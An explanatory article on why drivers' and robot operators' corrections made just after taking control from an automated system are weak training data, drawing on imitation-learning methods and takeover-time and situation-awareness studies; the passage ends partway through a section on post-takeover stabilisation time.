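# Why human demonstrations given right after taking over from an AI are poor training signal

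## What is recorded when a person takes over from an AI, and how is it used for training?

Self-driving cars and robots often have a human supervisor who can take control. A takeover is the moment when that person does so, with or without a prompt from the system. Many of these machines log their sensor readings and motor commands, and developers can use the log to train the next version of the system. They are most interested in the correction, which is what the person does between the takeover and the hand-back, when control returns to the machine. Corrections show a competent person dealing with exactly the situation that the machine got wrong, which makes them appealing as training data. However, the first seconds of a correction may be a poor guide to what the person wants or can do, because a moment earlier they were only supervising, or looking elsewhere.

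One takeover happened on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, on 27 February 2018. A Tesla was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, and detected the driver's hands on the wheel. Where an exit ramp splits from the main lanes, Autopilot turned the steering wheel 6 degrees towards the paved wedge in front of a concrete barrier. Two seconds later, the wheel was at a corrective angle of 1.3 degrees away from the wedge. Wagman's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* (2020) reported these figures from documents of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. The vehicle's data showed that the driver had also taken corrective action on earlier trips, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020). On 23 March, the car steered into the barrier at the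 same spot after detecting no hands on the wheel for six seconds, and the driver died in hospital. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Autopilot in Spotlight in New NTSB Reports on Crashes* (2020) noted that the steering error had also recurred four days before the crash, so the February correction had not changed what the car did there.

The log of such an episode has four parts. The first records the system's actions before the takeover, here the 6-degree turn and the two seconds in which the car headed for the wedge. The second covers the person's first seconds of control, when the driver countersteers and finds the lane again. If the driver keeps the wheel, the third is a stretch of settled manual control, which should look like any other driving by that person. The fourth is the hand-back, when the driver switches Autopilot on and the log returns to the system's commands. The NTSB gave no details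 beyond the two steering angles, so nobody outside the investigation can say when settled control began that morning.

A training set does not contain these boundaries unless someone marks them. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) marks some of them. It counts the early part of the system's driving as good enough, because nobody intervened, and the last part as bad. It can also count the start of the person's driving as bad, meaning that the car is somewhere it should not be. The method still copies the person's actions there, although whether they should be copied is in dispute.

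How ready a person is to take over depends partly on what the system let them do beforehand. Under partial automation, which the standards body SAE International calls Level 2, the car steers and controls speed while the driver must watch throughout. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier written for European regulators, places the company's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) at this level and says that the levels divide responsibility rather than rank technical ability. Under conditional automation, or Level 3, the car drives itself in set conditions and the driver may look away, but must take control when the system signals them to, which is called a takeover request. The industry shorthand, used by the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan in describing the plans of the British driving-software company Wayve, is "hands off" for enhanced Level 2 and "eyes off" for Level 3 and above. A Level 2 driver typically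 chooses to take over after noticing something, while a Level 3 driver may be occupied with another task, such as writing an email, when the request comes.

### Learning by imitation

Imitation learning trains a policy, the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation, to reproduce the actions a person took. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, uses demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing the whole task under their own control. A demonstration pairs the observation at each moment (such as camera images and speed) with the action the person took. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy until its outputs match the recorded actions.

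The weakness of this scheme is that a policy's own actions determine which situations it meets next. A good driver's recordings contain hardly any views of a barrier dead ahead, because good drivers do not end up facing one. A policy that drifts a little soon reaches views that its training data do not cover, where its output is close to arbitrary, and it drifts further. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quantify this in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, drawing on earlier work by two of them. Let ε be the probability that the policy errs in a situation taken from the expert's recordings, and T the number of steps in the task. If one error never led to another, the expected number of errors would be Tε. But the first error can occur at any step, and the policy may then err at every remaining step, so the expected number of extra errors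 can be on the order of T²ε. For example, a minute of driving at ten decisions a second gives T = 600. If the policy errs once in 10,000 decisions, Tε is 0.06 errors and T²ε is 36. This is the worst case, which some problems do reach, though errors would compound far less on a wide, empty road.

Ross and colleagues proposed to collect the missing situations by letting the policy find them. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

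1. An expert does the task, and a first policy learns from the recording.
2. The policy runs, either alone or with the expert's actions replacing its own at random steps, and the system stores every situation it reaches.
3. For each of these situations the expert supplies the action that they would have taken.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, a new policy learns from the whole collection, and the cycle returns to step 2.

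After enough rounds, at least one of the policies does worse than the expert by no more than uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the situations that the learners themselves reached, and u is the most that a single wrong action can worsen the result if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Where the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the gap grows with T instead of T². The guarantee therefore depends on an expert who recovers quickly, and it measures the policy against that expert's answers. If those answers are poor, DAgger will produce a policy that reproduces them in the situations where they matter. One of the experts in the original experiments, for the video game Super Mario Bros., was a near-optimal planning program, which has almost no reaction time, unlike a human driver.

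### Giving the person full control

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes the problems that arise when DAgger's expert is a person. If the policy has full control, the person's steering has no effect on the car, so they get no feedback about what it would have done. If control switches at random between the person and the policy, the car responds to only some of the person's movements. This feels like a lag in the steering, and people adapt their behaviour to lag. They also tend to overcorrect when they sense that they have less control, and the paper gives the example of pilots whose successive corrections have set an aircraft oscillating.

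HG-DAgger gives the person complete control for uninterrupted stretches and lets them choose when each stretch begins and ends. HG stands for human-gated; in a robot-gated method, the system decides when control changes hands. Training starts with behavioural cloning. The resulting policy then drives while the person watches. When the person judges that the car has entered an unsafe situation, they take the wheel, drive back to a safe one and press a button to return control. Only the state-action pairs from the person's own stretch enter the training set, and the next policy learns from the old and new data together.

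Kelly and colleagues tested the methods on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles, first in simulation and then in a real car with simulated obstacles. Every method started from a policy trained on 10,000 expert labels and received roughly 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the real car, the behavioural cloning policy left the road six times and hit one obstacle, DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger's policy did neither. Because the test was so small, Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a hint that HG-DAgger merits further trials. In simulation, DAgger's policies became unstable in the later rounds, as the person's share of control fell. Kelly and colleagues suspect that perceived lag had worsened the person's labels, but they did not measure the labels to check.

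All of this compares uninterrupted control with control that keeps switching between the person and the AI. It doesn't show how the first seconds after a takeover compare with the same driver's ordinary driving, and HG-DAgger records the person's actions from the first instant of control, at full weight. Kelly and colleagues concede in a footnote that their method does not suit tasks in which the person cannot quickly identify and react to danger. A slow reaction matters more at high speed. In one of their simulated tests, the car started at 4 to 5 metres per second, so it would cover at most ten metres in two seconds. At 70 miles per hour, about the speed of the fatal crash on Highway 101, a car covers roughly 63 metres in that time. Spencer and colleagues say that human gating reduces the burden of staying alert but does not eliminate it.

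### Two meanings of "value learning"

A developer can also use a correction to infer what the person values, rather than copy the action. This is called reward inference. From the countersteer on Highway 101, imitation learning would extract a rule like "with this view ahead, turn the wheel this far". Reward inference would extract a preference for the lane over the wedge, which a planning program could then use to choose actions in places where nobody has recorded any. Robot arms are a common setting for this work because, as Spencer and colleagues note in their survey of the field, a correction to an arm is hard to interpret and cannot be assumed to be optimal. One approach assumes that the person is noisily optimal, meaning that they are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes slip. This should help with occasional clumsy movements, but it helps less if people err in the same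 direction every time they take over. For example, if they brake hard whenever they are unsure, that habit is difficult to distinguish from a dislike of speed.

Some writers call reward inference "value learning", but the phrase can also mean learning a value function. In reinforcement learning, a system improves its policy by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward, and a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. Somebody must define the reward before a value function can be learned. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, train a value function that predicts how many steps a robot still needs to finish a job such as folding a shirt, with a large penalty for failure. People label whether each attempt succeeded. The function estimates progress towards success as defined by those labels, so it can't be used to discover that the owner likes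 shirts folded some other way. Bad corrections can harm both kinds of learning, but in different ways.

### Who trains on takeovers today

Amin and colleagues work at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company that trains its model on takeovers. The model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. An expert operator watches some of the robot's attempts and intervenes to correct mistakes, a method the company identifies as human-gated DAgger. The value function then labels each recorded action positive if it leaves the robot sufficiently better off than the function had predicted, and negative otherwise. The model learns from both kinds of action and is set to "positive" when the robot is working.

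The company marks all human corrections as positive without this sorting, as it does the demonstrations it uses to prepare the model for each task. It says this is reasonable assuming experts always provide good corrective actions. In the same paper, Amin and colleagues call intervening "a disruptive event" and write that even expert operators cannot guarantee interventions of consistent quality. The arms receive 50 commands a second, so the first three seconds of a correction contain 150 actions marked as positive.

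The robots were still useful, even though their training data included unsorted corrections. They made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, and on some of the hardest tasks the full method more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains came from autonomous attempts, corrections and the value function together, so we can't tell from them how good the corrections were.

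Car makers have been less specific. In December, Fortune (2025) quoted RJ Scaringe, chief executive of the electric-vehicle maker Rivian, on a fleet that picks out "important and interesting events" for training. Rivian describes vehicles that send pre-tagged episodes to its servers. Coconote's *Rivian Autonomy & AI Roadmap*, a machine transcript of the company's presentation, adds that a possible trigger is a difference between the path a human drove and the path the model predicted, after which the car saves all sensor data from before and after the event. A takeover would be an obvious candidate, but Rivian did not name takeovers, and such a trigger could also fire during ordinary manual driving. Tesla describes a network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans" but does not say how it selects that driving. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the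 world* gives a historical example from Wayve, whose first demonstration system learned to drive in a day while a safety driver occasionally corrected it.

### Three separate faults

The case against corrections rests on three faults, and each can occur without the others.

A correction may start late, after an intervention delay between the system's error and the person's takeover. On Highway 101 the delay was about two seconds, even though the driver had his hands on the wheel and, according to his family, knew that the car had problems there. However well he steered afterward, the log contains no human action for the moment when the car first turned the wrong way and the smallest adjustment would have been enough.

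The person may also act before they fully understand the situation. Situation awareness means perceiving the surroundings, understanding them and anticipating what comes next, and a driver who has just looked up may have only part of it. For example, a driver who sees a barrier but has not yet checked the neighbouring lane may brake when they would otherwise have steered. The driver can carry out the movement smoothly and still reject that choice ten seconds later.

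A driver who has just taken over may also have unsteady control. They may know exactly where the car should go but turn the wheel too far and then back again, because they have not yet felt how the car responds at that speed. A policy that imitates them learns the overshoot as well as the intended path. The two steering angles published from February 2018 are far too little data to show whether this driver's control was unsteady or his picture of the situation was incomplete. Researchers have had to run experiments to measure both, along with response times.

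"Poor" here means worse as training data than a demonstration the same person would give in the same situation if they had not just taken over. A poor demonstration can still be useful, because the value of a correction depends on where it was recorded as well as on what the person did. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, a policy trained on corrections did better than one trained on at least as many labels from ordinary demonstrations, which suggests that where a correction is recorded can matter a lot. A poor demonstration can also be a successful takeover. A driver who wrenches the wheel and misses a barrier has avoided a crash, but few people would want a car to learn to steer that way. Most of the driving research measures how quickly and safely people regain control, which does not by itself show how useful their steering is as training data.

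## How soon do people respond, and how soon do they understand the situation?

When a car signals its driver to take control, researchers usually measure the response as takeover time, which runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and finds that researchers disagree about where this interval ends. An international standard, ISO 21959, ends it at the start of manual driving. Some researchers take this to mean the first sign that the driver is physically ready, such as hands back on the wheel. Liang and colleagues, like many others, end it at the first input that deliberately controls the car, usually defined as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel.

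Measured response time can differ by a second or more depending on which action counts as the response. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) summarises a simulator experiment by Gold and others in which drivers looked up from another task after 0.5 seconds on average and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds. They first deliberately steered or braked after 2.1 seconds if they had 5 seconds to avoid a collision, and after 2.9 seconds if they had 7. On average they first checked a mirror after about 3 seconds, so some had probably begun to steer or brake before they looked behind them.

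McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues describe physical, visual and cognitive preparation as happening in parallel, with any of the three possibly finishing last, in *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*. For example, a driver who is eating may decide what to do before finding somewhere to put the food, but if their hands are empty, they may be holding the wheel long before they know where to steer.

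The thresholds are conventions, and they fit some takeovers badly. On Highway 101, the wheel turned 7.3 degrees from where Autopilot had put it, but it reached only 1.3 degrees past straight ahead in the corrective direction, which is too little to count if the angle is measured from straight ahead. A threshold also can't distinguish a deliberate movement from a startled jerk, although Liang and colleagues use one to capture conscious control.

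### What makes people faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. Its 520 mean takeover times, for different groups and conditions, averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the slowest case, drivers saw a 60-second countdown. In one of the fastest, with a mean of 0.87 seconds, they only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared.

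Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment to find out what causes such differences. The table gives the average change in seconds, and an asterisk marks averages based on five or fewer experiments.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 |
| Device in the driver's hand | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19* |
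| Other traffic present | +0.49* |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54* |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only request | −1.41* |

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the event that the system cannot handle, such as reaching a stationary car. People with a larger time budget tend to take longer to respond. Zhang and colleagues explain this using a distinction from earlier research on braking, between how quickly a driver can respond and how quickly they are motivated to. A driver who is in no danger may check the mirrors or adjust the seat before taking the wheel. A long takeover time alone therefore does not show whether the driver was slow or careful.

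People do not always wait longer when they have more time to take over. In an experiment by Wan and Wu, listed by Liang and colleagues, time budgets ranged from 3 to 60 seconds, but takeover times stayed between roughly 2 and 3 seconds, far below the 19.79-second mean under the 60-second countdown. The instructions or the form of the request may explain the gap, since drivers who see a countdown know that they can wait.

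Holding a device delays people mainly because they have to move their arms. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which this movement took longer than noticing and mentally processing the request. This delay is a poor measure of understanding, because the driver can look at the road while putting a phone down. Visual tasks without a handheld device had a smaller effect, and purely auditory or mentally demanding tasks had no significant effect on mean response time. Zhang and colleagues also found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers are cautious and take over promptly even when they don't need to.

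In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through several conditions, so they had already had practice before many of the recorded takeovers. Drivers facing their first takeover request on a motorway would probably be slower. The robot operators at Physical Intelligence, who intervene repeatedly as part of their job, are probably quicker than novices.

Two of Zhang and colleagues' rules for including experiments also limit how well the averages apply to corrections. They left out experiments in which participants had to keep a hand on the wheel, as the Highway 101 driver did, and they counted only takeovers that a request or a critical event made necessary. Operators who train a robot often step in because they expect trouble, without any signal to respond to. Their relevant interval is the intervention delay, which includes the time they need to notice that something is wrong. The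 mean takeover time was 2.14 seconds at Level 2, where the driver is supposed to be watching, and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. Only 62 of the 520 means came from Level 2, and five of the experiments used a real car.

### Why averages mislead

Most takeover times are short, but a few are much longer. Suppose ten drivers take 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 23 seconds. Their mean is 5 seconds, which is longer than eight of them took but less than a quarter of the slowest driver's time. Real distributions usually have a similar but less extreme shape. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was typically about 12% higher than the median in the 14 experiments for which they had both figures.

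The slowest responses occur when drivers have no need to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers on a simulated motorway with no urgent events. Requests to take over came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to EE World, and they took longer after working on another task. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton object to designing handovers around the mean or median response time because such designs fail the drivers who need the most time.

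Takeover times vary more in conditions where the average is longer. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation, so a group that is slow on average probably contains some people who are very slow. The published means also leave out drivers who never responded, because they have no takeover time. The averages therefore make drivers' responses look somewhat better than they are.

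A training set contains slow responses as well as typical ones. If the car is heading for a hazard, the slowest drivers take over when it is closest to it, so their corrections start from positions that a prompt driver would never have reached. The non-urgent delays that Eriksson and Stanton measured don't cause this problem, because a driver who waits 20 seconds on a clear motorway loses nothing and may know the traffic well by then.

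### How much time should the car give?

Researchers have tried to find a time budget that suits most drivers, and they often use 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed budget can work because people and situations vary too much. They divide the budget into the takeover time and a buffer, which is the time left after the takeover before the car reaches the event it can't handle. They calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds from ten experiments in which the researchers had recommended a budget. One experiment compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, and 4 seconds was the shortest that met the researchers' limit on collisions.

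One proposal is for the car to predict how long each driver will need and add a suitable buffer, instead of using a fixed time. Takeover performance should follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. With more time, they can respond calmly and take in the scene. Past the peak, performance slowly gets worse because the handover becomes inefficient and drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

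The evidence for the rising side of this curve is much stronger than for the falling side. Liang and colleagues tabulate 11 experiments with their recommended budgets, and in eight of these the recommendation was at least as long as the longest budget tested. Such experiments can show that 7 seconds is better than 4, but they can't show whether much longer budgets are worse. One of the few experiments to test much longer budgets, by Yin and Pan, found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues present the inverted U as a qualitative relationship and call for experiments to quantify it.

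Liang and colleagues include comfort and efficiency in "outcome" along with safety, and they expect safety to stay high after the peak. The decline after the peak therefore mostly reflects annoyance and wasted time. It gives no reason to think that a driver who has had 20 seconds to look around will steer worse than one who has had 10, although a driver who ignores the request altogether would be dangerous.

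Whether drivers use their spare time before or after they take the wheel matters for training. Suppose two drivers each have 8 seconds between the takeover request and the hazard. One takes over after 2 seconds, so the log of the correction includes 6 seconds of driving before the hazard, and the driver may spend much of that time working out what is going on. The other looks around for 6 seconds before taking over, so the log includes only 2 seconds of driving before the hazard. The second driver has a worse takeover time but probably makes a better-informed correction.

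### How researchers measure situation awareness

Researchers can't observe what a driver knows, so they infer it from answers, reconstructions of the scene or eye movements. In the standard method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter stops the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks about the scene, for example where the nearest car was and whether it was gaining. Many studies have found that people with higher SAGAT scores also do better at the task. Critics object that SAGAT samples awareness only when the simulation stops and that it relies heavily on memory. Someone may have known about a car, used that knowledge and forgotten it before being asked.

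In a related method, people rebuild the scene by placing cars on a plan of the road. This measures error on a continuous scale instead of marking answers right or wrong, but people have to turn a driver's view into a view from above, and some may do this badly even if they saw everything.

Eye tracking works while the person is driving and does not depend on memory. It can also suggest whether a driver anticipates a hidden hazard. If bushes obscure one end of a pedestrian crossing, a driver who looks there has probably understood that somebody might step out. But people sometimes look straight at something and don't register it, so a glance is only indirect evidence of knowledge.

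Asking drivers whether they feel ready is the easiest way to judge whether they understand the situation, but it seems to be a poor one. In the experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter, participants rated whether they had had enough time and how difficult the task was. Neither rating correlated significantly with how accurately they rebuilt the scene. This matters for human-gated training because nobody checks what the person knows when they take control.

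### How long it takes to understand a traffic scene

Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car driving at 100 km/h with four or six other cars nearby. Each person watched 24 clips of 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the other cars on a plan and marked whether each one was slower than, faster than or as fast as their own car. Two groups saw clips of the same traffic that ended at the same point but started at different points, so the researchers could separate the effect of viewing time from the difficulty of a particular scene.

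People needed different amounts of time for different parts of the scene:

- After about 3 seconds, they were as good at putting cars in the correct lane as they would get.
- The number of cars they placed stopped becoming significantly more accurate after about 7 seconds.
- Their errors in distance levelled off by about 12 seconds.
- Their judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds.

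This order makes sense because people have to find a car before they can watch how it moves. They split their gaze about equally between the road and the mirrors for the first few seconds, then looked mostly at the road.

These results don't show that every driver needs 20 seconds. The other cars in the clips were within 9 km/h of the viewer's speed, so their relative motion was hard to see. A car approaching 40 km/h faster than the viewer should be much easier to identify. Drivers also don't need every detail, and someone who only has to stay in lane behind another car can ignore most of the traffic behind them. On the other hand, the viewers only had to watch, while real drivers have to gather the same information during tasks such as putting down a phone, finding the pedals or steering.

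Simulator studies that let people drive have produced broadly similar times. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues, 2016) compared drivers who were always in control with drivers who resumed control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. While the car drove itself, the participants worked on another task for more than a minute and were told not to look at the road. Eye tracking showed that those who had driven throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than those who had resumed control 4 seconds beforehand. *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers* (Wright, Samuel and colleagues, 2016) reports that the drivers who resumed control needed at least 8 seconds to match those who had driven throughout. That minimum came from younger drivers, and the later study's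 title indicates that experience shortens the time.

This experiment is especially relevant to training data because it compared people who had just taken over with similar people who had been driving continuously, as they would in an ordinary demonstration. For the first several seconds, those who had just taken over noticed less. This result is about where people looked, not how they steered or braked.

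Drivers also notice more hazards when they have more time to look around before taking over. *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time to take over*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, summarises an experiment by Vlakveld and colleagues in which fifty people played a computer game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. Half of them received the request 4 seconds before they had to drive, and the other half 6 seconds before. The 4-second group looked at 29% of the hidden hazards on average. The 6-second group looked at 47%, so they still missed over half.

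*Minimum Time to Situational Awareness During Transfer of Control* (Knodler, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2020) appears to contradict these results. The study tested 21 young drivers who played solitaire, read, held a mock phone conversation or had no extra task while the car drove itself. An alert came 6 seconds before each hazard. Drivers with a visual task had spent about 30 seconds longer looking away from the road, yet the researchers found no significant difference in how well people anticipated hazards. They concluded that a 6-second warning is enough.

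The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. All the participants, including those with no task, had been riding in an automated car. There was no comparison group that had been driving continuously, so everyone's awareness might have been below normal. The alert also warned of a hazard, which may have prompted people to search for one. With only 21 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of distraction. It gives some reason to doubt that the type of distraction matters much after 6 seconds, but it does not show that awareness had fully recovered.

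### Acting on an incomplete picture

These times suggest that people often act before they understand the scene. They take over in under 3 seconds on average, while their knowledge of the positions and speeds of other cars keeps improving for 7 seconds or more. The figures come from separate experiments with different tasks, so we can't simply subtract one from the other. Other studies have examined action and knowledge together.

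Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, added a decision to the earlier experiment. Their 32 participants watched clips of 1 to 20 seconds, some of which ended with a hazard, a stationary car about 20 metres ahead. They had up to 5 seconds to choose between steering left, steering right, braking and doing nothing, and then they rebuilt the scene. At the end of the 1-second clips, 10% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror if there was a hazard, compared with 48% if there was none. Participants also placed the cars less accurately after 1-second clips with a hazard, which seems to have held their attention. With clips of 3 seconds or more, the hazard made no significant difference to the reconstructions.

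In 12 of the 16 hazard clips, at least one neighbouring lane was free and the correct answer was to move into it, but participants chose to brake in about a fifth of their decisions. Braking from 20 metres away at 100 km/h could not prevent the collision, though it would make it less severe. Lu, Happee and de Winter suggest that braking is a sensible precaution for somebody who is unsure.

The reconstructions suggest that some people may have braked because they falsely believed the left lane was occupied. In the clips where only that lane was free, people who had braked placed a car in it 35% of the time, compared with 5% for those who had correctly steered left. However, the figures come from only 23 braking decisions, and people might also have adjusted their memory to fit a choice they had already made. If this explanation is right, the braking was a reasonable response to what people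 believed, but a policy trained on a log of it would learn to brake beside an empty lane.

People could also choose correctly without an accurate picture of the situation. When cars blocked both neighbouring lanes, braking was the right answer, and participants chose it 107 times. In 24% of these cases they then placed no car in the left lane, and in 19% they placed none in the right. Either they had forgotten these cars or they had braked without knowing about them. Across the 32 participants, decision accuracy was almost unrelated to errors in the number or position of cars, although people who misjudged relative speeds tended to choose worse, with a correlation of −0.43. At least for simple choices, then, knowing the situation is only loosely related to choosing well, and a developer can't assume that every uninformed correction is bad.

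Better awareness may nevertheless help when a takeover is difficult. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) gave each of 113 drivers a single critical takeover in a simulator. The drivers read a text while the car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car. A takeover request sounded at that moment, with 8 seconds left before a collision. Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane, and the nearer one entered the blind spot 3 seconds after the request. Drivers therefore had about 5 seconds after the text stopped to see it in the mirror and judge its speed.

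Fifty of the 113 hit something, usually the nearer of the two fast cars. Immediately after the drive, all participants marked the vehicles they had seen on a plan of the road and indicated their relative speeds, for a score from 0 to 3. The drivers who had avoided a collision scored higher. This fits the idea that people crash because they act without knowing what is beside them, but the evidence is weak. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made. Because the test came afterwards, a crash could also have affected what people remembered.

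A takeover can be safe without being a useful training example. Of the 63 drivers who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed down greatly before moving left behind both fast cars, while 22 merged between them. Some of the 41 would have slowed down even with a full view of the traffic, but others may have done so because they did not know whether the gap was big enough. The researchers counted both maneuvers as successes, which is reasonable in a study of collisions, but someone selecting training data would want to know which drivers would have made the same choice after looking at the traffic for longer.

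People who respond faster can even be less prepared. Schnebelen and colleagues describe earlier research in which practice made drivers take over faster but did not improve where they looked. In another experiment, a harder secondary task did not delay drivers in putting their hands back on the wheel, but it made the takeover worse. Practised operators may therefore start correcting sooner without knowing any more about the scene.

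In the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), 97 people completed simulated motorway drives while reading, solving puzzles, eating, drinking or using a phone. They were asked to respond to a takeover request as soon as they felt ready and safe. Phone users often took over quickly while still busy with the phone. Holding a device slowed drivers in Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, presumably because they put it down first, but some phone users in this study seem not to have done so. According to the study's summary, they may not have understood what driving action the situation required.

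Participants in the same study rarely checked their mirrors after the request and looked mainly at the road and the speedometer. Mirrors mattered less in these two scenarios because neither required a lane change. Drivers only had to slow down at roadworks or speed up after congestion. They had also received only vague instructions about what a safe takeover involves. Still, a driver who has looked only ahead does not know what is behind the car, which may affect what they should do next.

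A vehicle log records a driver's first steering input when the wheel passes 2 degrees, so a person who steers with a game still running on their phone can look the same as one who has spent 6 seconds studying the traffic. A camera facing the driver would help a developer distinguish them by showing where they looked, but it would not show what they took in. The first input is good evidence of when a person acted, but it does not show that they understood the scene. In these simulator studies, many people were still missing important parts of it several seconds after the request.

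## How long does a driver's control stay abnormal after a takeover?

After their first deliberate input, drivers may weave, drift or change speed more than usual. The stabilisation time is the time from the takeover until a measure of control, such as lane position, settles at its normal level. Estimates from driving simulators range from under 5 seconds to more than 5 minutes, largely because researchers measured different things and tested drivers in different situations.

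### Measures of control

The most common measure is the standard deviation of lane position (SDLP), which shows how much a car moves from side to side. Suppose a simulator records the car's sideways position n times during a stretch of driving. If yᵢ is the position at the i-th recording and ȳ is the average of all n positions, then

SDLP = √[ Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / (n − 1) ]

SDLP measures how much a car weaves around its own average position and ignores the centre of the lane, so a car that runs perfectly straight with two wheels on the hard shoulder has an SDLP of zero. The result also depends on how long a stretch the researchers analyse, because slow drifting barely registers over short stretches. If a car drifts steadily sideways by 1 metre over a minute, its SDLP is about 0.29 metres for the whole minute but only about 0.02 metres for any 5 seconds of it.

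Other measures use the steering wheel. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) separated quick corrections from the slower movements a driver makes to follow the road. It divided the power of steering movements between 0.3 and 0.6 hertz (left-right cycles lasting roughly 1.7 to 3.3 seconds) by the power of all other steering. A high ratio may mean the driver is unsteady, but it can also mean they are paying attention and correcting small errors promptly. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) used a simpler measure called winding, the standard deviation of the steering wheel angle. Winding rises on a bend or during a lane change even if the driver steers perfectly.

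Researchers also check whether speed varies from moment to moment, although drivers often have good reasons to slow down. Time to collision is the distance to an object ahead divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it, so a car 40 metres behind a lorry and travelling 10 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 4 seconds. Many takeover studies report the lowest time to collision in each run, which indicates how close the driver came to crashing. Gruden and colleagues point out that this minimum doesn't show when the driver's control returned to normal.

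### The 40-second estimate

Merat and colleagues tested experienced drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds, on a motorway with gentle curves. An automated system drove at 70 miles per hour. In one drive it switched off every 6 minutes, and in another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. The driver then drove manually for a minute before the system took over again. The researchers divided the first of these minutes in each drive into twelve 5-second intervals.

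The standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) was lowest in the first 10 seconds after the automation switched off. It jumped between 10 and 15 seconds, then fell to between 0.1 and 0.2 metres. Quick steering corrections also started low, rose sharply after 10 seconds and levelled off after 35 to 40 seconds. Merat and colleagues concluded that drivers took at least 10 seconds to resume control properly and about 40 seconds to steer stably.

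If they are right, drivers did the least during the calmest part of the recording. The car could stay steady without much steering because the automated system had been keeping it in the centre of its lane, and small errors take several seconds to move a car sideways. A developer who selected recordings for steadiness would keep the first 10 seconds and might discard the more active steering that followed.

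The widely cited 40-second figure is less certain than it looks. Lane position and steering clearly changed over the minute, but the researchers read the settling time from graphs. They also had no recording of the same people driving manually throughout, because even the "Baseline" drive was almost entirely automated. They report results for 37 drivers, but the degrees of freedom in their tests imply that the analysis of lane position over time included only 20 of them, and the analysis of steering corrections only 24.

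### Shorter estimates

Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of cognitive load on drivers' State and task performance*, objected that a plateau on a graph is not a statistical estimate of stabilisation time, and proposed their own method. They recruited 42 drivers for a simulator at the University of Warwick and analysed 38. While the car drove itself for two and a half minutes, the drivers watched single digits appear on a phone. In the easiest version they said each digit aloud as it appeared, and in the harder versions they said the digit before it or the one two places back. A 10-second countdown then warned them to take over, and they drove manually for a minute.

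The researchers averaged each measure second by second over that minute. For each possible stabilisation time, they fitted a straight line to the one-second averages up to that point and a single average for the rest of the minute. They chose the time that gave the best fit, reasoning that the measure had risen or fallen steadily until then and had stopped changing afterwards.

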